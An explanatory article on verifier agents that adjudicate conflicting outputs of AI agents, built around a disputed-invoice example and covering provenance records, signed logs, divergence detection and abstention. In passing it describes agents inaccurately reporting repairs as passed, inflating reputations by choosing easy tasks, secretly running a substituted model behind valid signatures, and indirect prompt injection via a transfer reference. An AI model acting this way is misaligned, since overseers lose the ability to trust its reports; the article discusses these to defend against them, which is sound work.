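# Verifier agents that settle conflicts between AI agents

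## What is a verifier agent, and when is one called in?

A verifier agent is an AI agent that decides between the conflicting outputs of two other AI agents. Companies increasingly give related work to several agents at once, and occasionally two of them return answers that cannot both be right. When the company has no good reason to distrust either one, it can bring in a third agent to examine how each agent reached its answer. This verifier concludes that the first agent is right, that the second is right, that neither is, or that the evidence does not settle the question. In the last case the verifier abstains, meaning it keeps both claims open or passes the case to someone else.

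The role is older than language models. *Intelligent Techniques for Resolving Conflicts of Knowledge in Multi-Agent Decision Support Systems* (2014) lists negotiation, mediation and arbitration as the usual ways to end a conflict between software agents. Unlike a mediator, an arbitrator makes a decision that the parties must accept. A verifier is similar to an arbitrator, but it can also abstain.

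Today's agents run on language models. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, describe such an agent as an autonomous system that uses reasoning, planning, memory and tools to perceive its surroundings and act towards a goal. It observes, reasons and acts in a loop. Many of its actions are tool calls, which are structured requests, such as a database query, to outside software that returns a result. Between calls the agent usually writes out its reasoning. That text helps anyone who later reviews the work, but Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, warn that a model's written thoughts do not always match its internal state.

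Two tools from cryptography help a verifier check records. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one character of the file changes. A digital signature is a code attached to a message. Only the holder of a secret key can create it, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows who signed the message and that nobody has altered it since, but the message can still be false.

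### A disputed invoice

Agent A reports that a 48,000-euro invoice is unpaid, citing Monday's record in the company's ledger. On Wednesday, agent B reports that the same invoice is paid, citing a summary of the bank feed, the transactions that the bank sends to the company. A sub-agent wrote that summary for B and did not sign it.

The company trusts both agents in the limited sense that it accepts their identity and their authority to do this work, and their past work gives it no reason to dismiss their reports unread. Either agent can still be wrong. If someone acts on the wrong report, the company may chase or repeat a payment that has already gone through, or leave a real debt unsettled.

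A's evidence comes straight from the ledger but is two days old, while B's is newer but second-hand and unsigned. Both reports could be accurate for their own dates if the money moved on Tuesday, so the verifier needs to be asked whether the invoice is paid as of a specific date, in this case Wednesday.

### Why trusted agents disagree

Stale data is probably the most common cause of conflict. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, describes a user who asks an agent to deploy an application. The agent's memory holds an old server address from earlier sessions, while a newer instruction file from the developers gives a different one. The two conflict even though there has been no attack and both components have worked as designed. According to *KC-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents handle such conflicts, they can lead to a wrong action, such as querying the wrong account.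 Testing each agent's work separately may not help. According to *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), checks on the output of each subtask do not test whether the agents were working from the same state of the world.

The agents may also have read the task differently. A might take "paid" to mean that the ledger shows a matching payment, while B takes it to mean that the money has left the account. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses a classification of conflicts with a separate label for this, "complementary information". The label applies when a question is worded so loosely that several answers fit without contradicting each other. The other labels cover sources that agree, opposing opinions or research results, outdated information, and wrong or misleading information.

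Another cause is bad reasoning. B's sub-agent could have matched a real transfer of 48,000 euros to the wrong invoice. The worst cause is a compromised input. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) describes indirect prompt injection, in which a document that the model retrieves contains a hidden instruction meant to hijack it. The free-text reference on a bank transfer could contain such an instruction. B's good record offers little protection, because B may be faithfully passing on what its sub-agent wrote.

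If no agent is assigned to settle a conflict, the next model that reads both claims will probably settle it without saying so. Pandey tested three open-weight models on 52 conflicts between memory and instruction files, in 1,383 runs. The models did not consistently follow either source. Moving the instruction file closer to the task made them follow it more often in factual and procedural conflicts, but less often in conflicts about format. In 89% of runs, the model did not mention the contradiction. These figures may not carry over to disputes between agents, because each conflict was between two texts given to one model and the models were not the strongest available. But an agent that receives A's and B's reports side by side is in much the same situation.

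### Why votes and rankings do not settle it

Systems usually combine several agents' answers by counting votes. Motger and colleagues reviewed 141 studies of multi-agent debate, in which agents argue over several rounds before the system gives an answer. Among the designs that spelled out a decision rule, 46.4% used a majority vote. Across all the designs, the agents decided as a group in 52.3% and a judge decided in 39.1%. Another 4.0% used a hybrid, the design most similar to a verifier, which usually calls in a judge only after a tie or a failure to agree.

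A vote between two agents ties whenever they disagree. Sailors used to say that a ship should carry one chronometer or three, never two, because with two they could tell that one was wrong but not which. *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) proves a general version of this. If swapping two contestants leaves all the available information unchanged, no rule that ignores their names can rank one above the other. The rule must either leave the tie standing or use something arbitrary, such as a coin flip or alphabetical order. One vote for "paid" and one for "unpaid" is such a case. A verifier can make progress because it looks at A's and B's records, which the vote ignores and which do differ, since one contains a two-day-old ledger entry and the other an unsigned summary.

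Adding a third voter breaks the tie, but when A and B have split on a yes-or-no question, the third vote alone decides the outcome. If the third agent is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of theirs, the majority is right in 80% of these disputes, no better than that agent alone. The case for majorities rests on the Condorcet jury theorem, under which a group of voters who are each right more often than wrong is more accurate than a single voter. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) notes that this guarantee fails when the voters' errors are not independent. Three agents that all read Monday's ledger will agree on Wednesday, but their agreement adds no evidence that they are right.

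Ranking the agents by trust works little better. Suppose A has been right on 97% of past yes-or-no questions and B on 95%, with independent errors. A alone is right in 0.97 × 0.05 = 4.85% of cases, and B alone in 0.03 × 0.95 = 2.85%. So they disagree in 7.7% of cases, and A is right in about 63% of those. A company that always sided with A would get more than a third of its disputes wrong. Weighting the votes by track record gives the same result, because the heavier of two votes always wins. The track record may also be misleading. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

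Ranking agents works better when they have different jobs. In *S5-SHB Agent* (2026), a smart-home design, an arbitration agent handles conflicting commands to the same device. The safety agent has the highest priority, and the arbitration agent consults a language model for conflicts that don't involve the safety agent. A fire alarm should outrank an energy saver regardless of their past accuracy, but two agents that both report on invoices have no comparable difference to rank them by.

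### Scoring, monitoring and settling a dispute

The word "verifier" is also used more broadly, for systems that check one piece of work. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that extracts the claims from a completed agent run, checks them and returns a verdict with the evidence. On 445 recorded runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1, it identified good work more accurately than the strongest competing method, in which a language model gives scores. Settling a dispute takes this kind of evidence, but the system uses it to judge whether a run did what the task required. When it compares several attempts, it can choose any that works. In the invoice case, a checker that saw only A's report could confirm that the ledger record exists and that A read it correctly, while one that saw only B's could confirm that B repeated the summary accurately. Both reports might pass, which would leave the conflict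 unresolved.

Monitoring differs from a verifier's work in timing and purpose. Tomašev and colleagues define monitoring as systematically observing, measuring and verifying the state, progress and outcomes of a delegated task. A monitor can follow a single agent as it works, so that someone can step in when things go wrong. A verifier normally starts after both agents have finished, and the monitoring logs may be its best evidence.

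*EChO-Agent* (2026), a system that answers questions about audio recordings, includes a small-scale verifier. The system produces two candidate answers and adopts the shared answer if they agree. If they differ, the verifier rechecks the chain of evidence and picks the candidate whose reasoning fits it better. It always picks one of the two, even when both are wrong. *ORBITER* (2026), a paper on delivery planning, points out that a report of a disagreement lists the rival options but not the evidence that would settle it, so someone still has to work out what to look up.

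### Four routes to verification

Tomašev and colleagues propose four ways to verify delegated work. The first is direct inspection, where the party that ordered the work checks the result itself. This suits results that are easy to see and have an objective standard, such as code that comes with tests. If that party lacks the expertise or access, it can use the second method and turn to a trusted third party, which might be "a specialized auditing agent", a certified human expert or a panel. The third is cryptographic proof, where the agent proves mathematically that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input, and can do so without revealing private data. The fourth is game-theoretic agreement, where several agents check the same result and those who give the majority answer share a reward. Each agent therefore has an incentive to report what it expects the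 others to find.

A verifier agent belongs on the second route, as a trusted third party. Unlike the auditor in this framework, which usually checks one piece of work against a specification, the verifier examines two pieces of work that contradict each other. It can also use methods from the other routes. In the invoice case, it could look for the transfer in the bank account, which is direct inspection by someone other than the customer. A cryptographic proof could show that the sub-agent's program produced the summary from the feed it received, but not that the feed was complete. Game-theoretic agreement would need more agents and would have the same weakness as any majority whose members share a source.

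The framework also assigns responsibility down a chain of agents. An agent that delegates part of its task must check the result and give its own client a signed statement that it did so. B's report came without this statement, so the verifier has more to establish for itself, though the omission doesn't mean B is wrong.

### When there is no fact to check

Someone can look up the answer to the invoice dispute, but some disputes can't be settled that way, even with better records. Pandey separates conflicts about what is true from conflicts about what an agent ought to do. In one conflict of the second kind, a user's saved preference forbids database migrations without explicit approval, while the developer's instructions order the agent to migrate at once whenever it finds a mismatch. Checking the logs can't settle whether the user's caution or the developer's wish to keep the service running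 should take priority, so a person with authority over both has to choose.

Disputes about interpretation lie somewhere in between. For example, whether a transfer that has left the account but not yet arrived counts as "paid" depends on the company's accounting policy. A verifier can apply a written policy if one covers the case, but otherwise it would be making policy itself.

In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) try to distinguish a clash of values from a misunderstanding of the case by comparing the agents' reasoning as well as their conclusions. Agents that reason alike but reach opposite conclusions probably agree on the facts and weigh them differently, so the case goes to a human. If their reasoning also differs, they may not share the same picture of the case, so the system first looks for more context. Wawer and Chudziak tested this on 600 social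 media posts that people had rated for hate speech. Five agents, using the same model but given different moderation outlooks, decided whether to keep or remove each post. The human raters had tended to disagree much more about the posts that split the agents than about those on which the agents agreed.

The evidence was much weaker for the finer distinction, between cases where the agents reasoned alike but reached different conclusions and cases where their reasoning differed too. On a scale from 0 to 1, human disagreement averaged 0.78 in the first group and 0.75 in the second, which is little reason to handle the two differently. Wawer and Chudziak also limit the test to questions of value. On a factual question, similar reasoning with opposite conclusions looks like an error, so someone has to decide whether a question is about value or fact before using the test. For open-ended matters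 of taste, Tomašev and colleagues fall back on panels of adjudicators and financial bonds.

### A system that consolidates conflicting drafts

Some products add a third model that does not decide between the other two. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, announced the company's Council feature, which gives the same question to an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. A "judge model" then summarises where the two reports agree and diverge. According to Microsoft's support page, the user receives both full reports and chooses between them or combines them.

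In *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning*, Bandara, Hewa and colleagues (2025) have a separate reasoning agent make the final decision. Their system sends the same prompt to several models, which work without seeing each other's drafts. Once all have finished, the reasoning agent receives every draft word for word, compares them, and either resolves each conflict or marks the point as uncertain. In one application, the models write podcast scripts from news articles, and the reasoning agent is instructed to prefer details that several drafts share, drop speculative or conflicting ones, and add no facts of its own.

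The published scripts show how the rule is applied. Three models wrote drafts about a federal immigration operation in Charlotte, North Carolina. Two drafts mentioned "scores" of agents, and the third mentioned hundreds who could go there. The final script has "scores". It also includes a start date that appeared in only one draft, but hedges it with "some updates say". Bandara and colleagues report that the podcast system invents far less than a single model, but they give no figure.

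This policy is sensible for a news summary, since leaving out a doubtful detail does little harm. It would work badly for the invoice, because two conflicting drafts give no majority, and dropping the detail they disagree on would remove the only thing the company wanted to know. In the podcast application, the reasoning agent also works from the drafts alone, so it cannot check the articles to find out which number was right. The system does keep all the drafts and consolidation decisions for later audit, so a person who doubts the final script can at least trace which model wrote what.

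## What does a provenance chain show, and what can it not show?

A provenance chain is the linked record of the sources, tool calls, agents and steps that led to an output. A verifier that reopens the invoice dispute starts with two chains, one for each report. With a good chain, the verifier can trace "paid" or "unpaid" back to the document where the claim began and see which agent handled the claim at each step. But even a complete chain may not show whether that document was correct.

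### What a usable record holds

Much of the work on agent records builds on PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its three building blocks. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a ledger entry. An activity, such as a database query, takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent, such as a person or a running program, bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions. Named relations connect the three. For example, an activity "used" an entity, or one agent "acted on behalf of" another. The agent that delegated the work keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

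The two invoice chains look like this, with arrows running from source to report:

```
A:  ledger entry (Monday) → A's query → query result → A's report: "unpaid"

B:  bank feed → sub-agent's summarising → unsigned summary → B's report: "paid"
```

The query and the summarising are activities. A, B and the sub-agent are agents, and everything else is an entity.

If the records are accurate, A's chain shows that the ledger listed no payment on Monday, but it does not cover Tuesday or Wednesday. B's chain shows that B received a summary with the invoice marked as paid. It does not show that the bank feed contained the transfer, because only the sub-agent read the feed. To check this, the verifier needs the sub-agent's own records of which transactions it fetched, when it fetched them, and which one it matched to this invoice.

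A usable record of each step holds the inputs and their versions, the time, the tool call with its arguments, the exact result, the agent responsible, and links to the earlier steps it relied on. For A's query, the record needs both the time the query ran and the time the ledger last took in new bank data. Recording only the first would make old data look current.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to language models. It adds the prompt, the response, the model's name and settings, and each tool run, and links these to the surrounding workflow data. The test case is a workflow under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which a language model helps to control a metal 3D printer. The model's decision about one layer feeds into its decision about the next, so one mistake can spread through the whole part. An engineer who finds a flaw has to trace it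 back through earlier decisions to the prompt or sensor reading where it began. A short piece of code attached to each tool records its inputs and outputs, so the record doesn't depend on the model to report them.

A link in the chain can show that an agent used a source without showing that its output derives from that source. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes a colour that never reaches the canvas. The painter used that paint, but the picture does not derive from it. Similarly, B's sub-agent may have fetched the right transaction and then written its summary from a different one. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, therefore sorts links by how they came about. The software that runs an agent can log directly that a step used a document. A person or a model judges afterwards whether the document supports the conclusion.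 The weakest links are those the agent declares itself, such as a citation or a line of its written reasoning.

### How hashes and signatures protect the record

The verifier also needs to know that nobody has altered the record since the event. Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a log for this purpose, modelled on the public logs that expose wrongly issued website certificates. It works as follows:

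1. When an agent acts, it writes a short event record with its identity, an action number, the time, the type of action (their example is approving an invoice) and a hash of the context, such as the policy version in force. The agent signs the event with its secret key.
2. The log hashes the signed event. The resulting hash is called a leaf.
3. The log joins the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results, until a single hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. A change to any event would change its leaf, every hash above it and the root.
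4. At intervals, the log signs the root together with the time and the number of events so far.

Suppose the log holds eight events and the third is A's ledger query. To check that the query is in the log, the verifier hashes event 3 itself and asks for three other hashes: the leaf of event 4, the combined hash of events 1 and 2, and the combined hash of events 5 to 8. It then computes

h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)
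h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)
root = H(h₁₋₄, h₅₋₈)

where H is the hash function. If the answer matches the signed root, event 3 was in the log, in exactly this form, when the log signed it. This is an inclusion proof. It stays short as the log grows: a log of a million events needs only about 20 hashes. A second kind of proof, a consistency proof, shows that Monday's log is an unchanged beginning of Wednesday's, so nobody has removed or rewritten an early event in between.

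The verifier then checks the signature on the event against the public key in the agent's published profile and repeats both checks for every earlier agent in the chain. The company must also keep the underlying documents, because nobody can rebuild a ledger entry from its hash.

Few agent systems seem to protect their provenance records against tampering. Wang and colleagues found no mention of signing or tamper detection in the descriptions of the monitoring and provenance systems they reviewed. With an ordinary log, the verifier has to trust whoever stores it, and in a dispute between two companies, one of them may be storing it.

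### Signed outputs and delegation records

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) looks at agents run by different companies. After something goes wrong, an investigator wants to know which company released a text and whether the other company had really asked for the work. The paper's design has a separate record for each question.

The output record shows what text an agent released. The software that hosts the agent hashes the exact text and signs the hash along with the time, an expiry date and a one-time number that prevents reuse. The agent never holds the signing key and cannot fill in the signed fields. The delegation record links a sub-agent's work to the agent that requested it. Each record also contains a signed count of the steps before it, so the verifier notices if someone hands over a shortened chain.

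In the strictest version, both companies must sign the link between their agents. Suppose B's sub-agent belongs to an outside supplier and a thief steals the supplier's key. If only the supplier signs delegation records, the thief can forge one showing that any agent, even A, ordered the work. If the client must sign too, the verifier rejects the forgery. The second signature doesn't help if the thief has both keys or rewrites steps that took place entirely within the supplier's own systems.

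Liu and Yu tested the design on a small live workflow in which one agent called a second, and the second used a tool and then wrote its answer with a language model. They ran 30 tasks with no evidence, 30 with one signature per link and 30 with two. All 30 tasks with two signatures passed verification, and the verifier rejected a link forged with the sub-agent's key alone, which the one-signature version accepted.

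The average task took 813.1 milliseconds with two signatures and 770.8 with no evidence, a difference of 5.5%. With one signature it took 826.2, longer than with two, so ordinary variation between runs is probably about as large as the difference being measured. The added time is small next to the language model, which accounted for 681.3 milliseconds of the average task with two signatures. The test ran on a single laptop, so it leaves out network delays. If the client's signing service is offline, the client's agent can't delegate work to another company.

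### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature on B's summary would be just as valid if the sub-agent had matched the transfer to the wrong invoice. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues write in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an internet standard for logs of signed statements, that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable". If the verifier finds that a signed summary is false, the signature at least identifies the sub-agent to investigate.

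A compromised agent is harder to deal with. Zhou (2026) points out in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* that an agent with a valid certificate (a signed document that vouches for its identity and tools) can secretly run a different model and sign its outputs, and every cryptographic check will still pass. Zhou proposes running the declared model on a sample of the recorded inputs and comparing the outputs. If 50 randomly chosen checks all pass, then with 99% confidence the two models differ noticeably on at most about 9% of such requests.

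The remedy works only for models that give nearly the same output each time. Zhou found that repeated outputs scored 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 0.169 for Kimi K2.5, on a measure where 1 means identical text. Zhou also proves that one uncheckable agent breaks the chain for every agent after it, because the later agents may have worked perfectly on a bad input. If the sub-agent is uncheckable, for instance, rerunning B would show only that B read the summary correctly.

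Logs can also be incomplete. If the sub-agent ran a second query that was never logged, every proof for the logged events would still be valid, because an inclusion proof shows that an event is in the log, not that the log is complete.

A log may also present a claim as if it were an observation. The entry "payment confirmed" could mean that the bank's system returned a confirmation, or only that an agent wrote those words. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (Lei and Lei, 2026) examines this problem on AITRAP, a live platform where agents solve problems together. A coordinating account had announced a series of repairs to the platform's software and marked them as passed. In October 2026, Lei and Lei checked the ten announcements that named a specific code change by looking for each change in the named file.

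Lei and Lei confirmed six of the ten announced repairs. The code for two others was in a different file, and the code for another was in a file of the right name in another directory. The code for the last repair was also there, and they could not reproduce their earlier negative verdict because they had not written down the rule behind it. Because some form of the protective code turned up in all ten cases, the study is better evidence of inaccurate reports than of missing repairs. It is also very small, and Lei and Lei themselves operated the account that made the announcements.

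A verifier can usefully distinguish between record evidence, which is the agents' logged account of what happened, and direct evidence, which is what the verifier finds by inspecting the source, file or system itself. An announcement that a repair passed is record evidence. Opening the file gives direct evidence, which in this case showed that the record was wrong.

### When two chains lead back to one source

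A verifier might look for other agents that support A or B, but their agreement adds no evidence if they all read the same source. Likewise, if the company's own ledger imports the bank feed, an entry that later changes to "paid" does not independently confirm what B found in the feed.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for what such overlapping sources are worth. Suppose there are k sources whose errors follow a normal distribution and are equally large on average, with the same correlation ρ between any two of them. Together they are worth

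k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent sources. Three sources with uncorrelated errors count as three, and three exact copies (ρ = 1) count as one. At a correlation of 0.5, three sources are worth 1.5, and even a thousand are worth slightly less than two. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes a system that applies this discount to groups of sources with a common origin.

A simpler remedy is to tell the model that weighs the reports to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this on invented yes-or-no cases for which they could calculate the correct probability exactly. Each case had two sources, each source passed on three reports, and each report was right 65% of the time. When a source's three reports were copies, counting the source once was exactly right. When the reports shared a source's name but erred independently, three agreeing reports should have counted as three, but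 the rule counted them as one. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases of this second kind, and their answers moved further from the correct probability. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. So a verifier has to find out how much the reports depend on each other, which it can't tell from a shared source label alone.

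Provenance chains can help here only with the links they record. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that agents may also overlap because they share a model family, a document collection or a tool. Access to the originals doesn't always solve the problem either. In an experiment reported in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents reading a shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, even when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the outcome. The paper suggests that when agents pass on summaries, the system should record which fragments support the conclusion and which connections an agent added. In B's summary, the transfer of 48,000 euros would be a fragment. The match between that transfer and this invoice, which most needs checking, would be a connection the sub-agent added.

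### Grading everyone who passed the claim on

*Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) borrows a method from hadith scholarship, the study of sayings attributed to the Prophet Muhammad. These sayings had passed from person to person, so Muslim scholars paired each one with its *isnad*, the full chain of people who had transmitted it, and graded every person in the chain.

In Raja's framework, the transmitters are sources, programs, models and people. Each has a grade of reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected, with separate grades for separate subjects, and a new version of a model starts ungraded. In general, a chain is only as good as its weakest transmitter, and a chain with a missing step counts as weak however good the rest of it is. A second chain that shares no transmitter with the first can raise the grade, up to a limit. The system also checks the content separately against what it already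 holds, and the two results together determine what happens to the claim:

| Chain | Content is consistent | Content contradicts what is held | Content cannot be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, every transmitter reliable | Use | Human review | Use with a caveat |
| Complete, some transmitters ungraded or middling | Use with a caveat and look for a second chain | Hold for review | Hold for review |
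| Weak transmitter or missing step | Hold until a second chain supports it | Quarantine | Hold for review |
| Rejected transmitter | Reject, and quarantine the transmitter | Reject, and quarantine the transmitter | Reject, and quarantine the transmitter |

Raja tested the framework on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, with four simulated transmitters that corrupted between 1% and 18% of the claims they handled. The system rejected one transmitter and quarantined all 4,057 claims that had passed through it. That transmitter corrupted only 15% of its claims, so most of the quarantined ones were probably sound. The system used audits to assign suitable grades to three of the four transmitters. It never graded the worst one, which corrupted 18% of its claims, because the audit data included too few of that transmitter's claims in any one subject.

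The main comparison was inconclusive. Raja wanted to compare the error rates of the framework and a simpler method when both approved the same share of claims. The framework approved no corrupted claims, but it never approved more than 4.8% of all claims, because its content checker could not reach a verdict on most real prose. The simpler method would have been a weak test anyway, because its made-up confidence scores had almost no relation to whether a claim was corrupted.

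Raja tested the rule about second chains separately. It raised the grade in all 104 matching pairs of statements from two physics textbooks, and in all 603 pairs from the standard and Simple English editions of Wikipedia. It also correctly did not raise the grade in eight Wikipedia cases designed to fail, but Raja ran no such cases on the textbooks. The system decides whether two chains are independent by comparing their transmitters, model families and original sources, so two textbooks that repeat the same old mistake would pass as independent.

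For the invoice, the framework would probably treat A's claim better than B's. The conflict between them sends A's claim to human review if every transmitter in its chain is reliable, and B's to quarantine if the sub-agent's steps are missing from its chain. But B is right if the money moved on Tuesday. The grades measure how reliably agents pass claims on, so an accurate copy of an out-of-date ledger entry can earn the highest grade. In an earlier trial on physics textbooks, Raja's prototype found 19 contradictions, and in every one both statements were true under their own conditions. The remedy was to write those conditions into the claims, which for the invoice would mean including the date.

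## How does a verifier find where two agents diverged and choose between them?

A verifier can settle a conflict between two agents by comparing their provenance chains in six stages. It confirms that the answers conflict, splits both chains into steps, aligns the steps, finds the first point where they disagree, gathers evidence on both sides of that disagreement, and then either decides which agent was right there or abstains.

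### Do the answers really conflict?

Adding dates to the two claims may end the invoice dispute. But if A's report means the invoice is still unpaid on Wednesday, the conflict remains and the verifier has to investigate further.

Different answers are often compatible. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, put 739 questions, ten times each, to an Adobe system that answers questions about product documentation. They compared every pair of answers to the same question, using a language model to set aside pairs that gave the same answer in different words. This left 8,092 of 33,255 pairs, about 24%. In 1,454 of these, the two runs had searched in the same way and only the final text differed. The most common difference in this group was that one answer was more complete, and only 185 pairs contradicted each other. In one contradictory pair, one answer was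 that users cannot reset a certain kind of test environment, and the other was that they can, "with caution".

### Finding the point of divergence

The verifier needs both records broken into the same kind of steps before it can compare them. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) describes a program that turns each coding agent's log into a sequence of labelled actions, aligns two sequences, and marks the blocks that have no counterpart or come in a different order.

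The first difference in wording is almost useless to a verifier. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that two runs of the same coding agent on the same task diverge within the first 1% of the record, sometimes after a handful of words. Comparing the agents' actions is more useful. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) counts a divergence when two runs act on different targets, write different content to the same target, get different results from similar actions, or when only one of them takes an action. The agents' reasoning also matters, because *AgentDiff* (2026) reports runs that start with the same action but whose reasoning diverges from the second step.

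Programs often match steps by cosine similarity. They turn each text into a list of numbers, such as how often each word occurs, and calculate

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. "The invoice is paid" and "the invoice is unpaid" share three of their four words, so their word-count similarity is 3 / (2 × 2) = 0.75. Gupta and colleagues used word counts to compare searches and reasoning, and treated two pieces of reasoning as different only below 0.45. A rule like that would match these two opposite findings as the same step. Lists produced by a language model capture more of the meaning, but someone still has to set the threshold.

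Using these rules, Gupta and colleagues traced each of the 8,092 differing pairs to the first step where the runs acted differently. That step was a search in 43.9% of pairs, and in nearly half of those the runs had started with a different number of searches. The first difference was reasoning in 17.0% of pairs, extra steps in one run in 12.2%, and a different choice of tools or document collections in 5.9%. They did not test other thresholds, which might change these shares.

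The first difference between two runs may not be the cause of their conflict. One run can start with three searches and another with four, and both can still find the right page. *SWE-Trail* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave two models a successful and a failed attempt at the same software repair and asked for the first meaningful difference in the agents' decisions. Of 43 repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol found a point where the two attempts were comparable in 26 and GLM-5.1 found one in 31, but only 20 repairs were on both lists. Some disputes may have no clear point of divergence, and whether one seems to exist depends partly on which model looks for it.

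If the software can restore the state just before the split, the verifier can try both routes. Li and colleagues do this when collecting training data. Their system runs two options for a few steps from the same starting point, and a model compares the results without knowing which option the agent would have taken by default. (For a computation that anyone can replay exactly, repeatedly halving the record finds the first wrong step and can guarantee the verdict.)

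In the invoice case, the agents first diverged when A queried the ledger and B relied on a summary of the bank feed. To see whether this explains the conflict, the verifier can rerun A's query on Wednesday's ledger. If the ledger now shows the invoice as paid, A's answer was probably out of date. If it still shows no payment, the ledger may be slow to import transactions, or B's sub-agent may have matched a transfer to the wrong invoice.

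### Gathering evidence and reaching a verdict

The verifier next needs a check whose result depends on which agent is right. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for reports, spreadsheets and code. Its disagreement resolver finds a claim on which several attempts differ, traces each version to its source, and picks the check that should best distinguish them. It then drops every version that the result contradicts. If none survives, it records a new answer only if the evidence establishes one, and otherwise leaves the claim open.

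The best check is the one that should remove the most uncertainty. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the value of a check is H before it minus the average H after it. The resolver judges this roughly rather than calculating it, but the invoice shows how it works. Suppose the verifier thinks "paid" and "unpaid" equally likely, so H is 1 bit.

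- Reopening Monday's ledger entry gains 0 bits, because the entry would look the same either way.
- Rerunning the query on Wednesday's ledger gains about 0.4 bits if a Tuesday payment has a 60% chance of having reached the ledger. A result of "paid" would settle the matter, but "unpaid" would still leave a 29% chance that the money had moved.
- Searching the bank account for the transfer gains nearly 1 bit, provided the verifier can see every transaction and tell which invoice each one paid.

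The bank account is therefore the place to look, and what the verifier finds there determines the verdict:

| Finding in the bank account | Verdict for Wednesday |
|---|---|
| A transfer of 48,000 euros on Tuesday for this invoice | B is right |
| No payment for this invoice | A is right |
| A transfer of 48,000 euros for a different invoice, and no other payment | A is right |
| A part payment of 20,000 euros | Neither is right |
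| No access to the account, or a transfer that could belong to either invoice | Undecided |

In the second and third rows, A is right even though its evidence was two days old. The verdict is about the answer and is only weak evidence of how well either agent worked.

The verifier should cite evidence for both sides. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), any claim that two sources disagree must cite both, and the system fetches the cited material again before accepting the claim. Good evidence can matter more to the verifier's choice than a better argument. In *StructAgent* (2026), a model chose the most credible of five completed attempts at each computer task. Its choices were useful only when it also received the final state of the files and web pages, and were otherwise harmful or close to random.

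A verifier needs an explicit option to abstain. When two equally authoritative instructions conflict, models rarely decline to choose. By one count in *Silent Arbitration* (2026), they followed one instruction in 47% of responses and refused in 2%. *VeriCUA* (2026), which checks single computer tasks, lets its verifier answer "abstain" and limits how many inspections it can make.

Zhang and colleagues tested VeriHarness on ten attempts at each task, with the same model doing and checking the work. With Claude Opus 4.8, the disagreement resolver alone raised the average score over five benchmarks from 49.6 to 54.3. In a separate comparison, a verifier with the same tools but no such procedure got only about half the gain from choosing among the attempts.

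However, a verifier that looks only at where the attempts diverge can miss mistakes they share. In Zhang and colleagues' worked example, two attempts take a company's revenue from a draft report as 100 million dollars, and a third takes it from the final report as 120 million dollars. The version history shows that the final report replaced the draft, which settles the amount. But all three attempts give the currency as dollars when it should be euros. Zhang and colleagues use a second checker to look for such shared mistakes. On one benchmark of professional tasks, 34% of the values that all ten attempts agreed on were wrong.

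### How AgentAuditor compares lines of reasoning

AgentAuditor applies alignment and divergence to written reasoning. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, designed it for groups of agents that have answered the same question. It works as follows:

1. It splits each agent's reasoning into short steps, each meant to hold one calculation, fact or inference.
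2. It adds the steps to a tree one at a time. If a new step's cosine similarity to an existing step at that position reaches a set threshold, the two merge, and the merged step takes the average of their number lists. Otherwise the new step starts a branch. Each branch keeps a list of the agents that followed it.
3. Wherever the tree splits, it prepares a packet with the shared steps before the split, the next few steps of each branch, and the number of agents behind each.
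4. A language model, the auditor, picks a branch and moves on to the next split until it reaches an answer.

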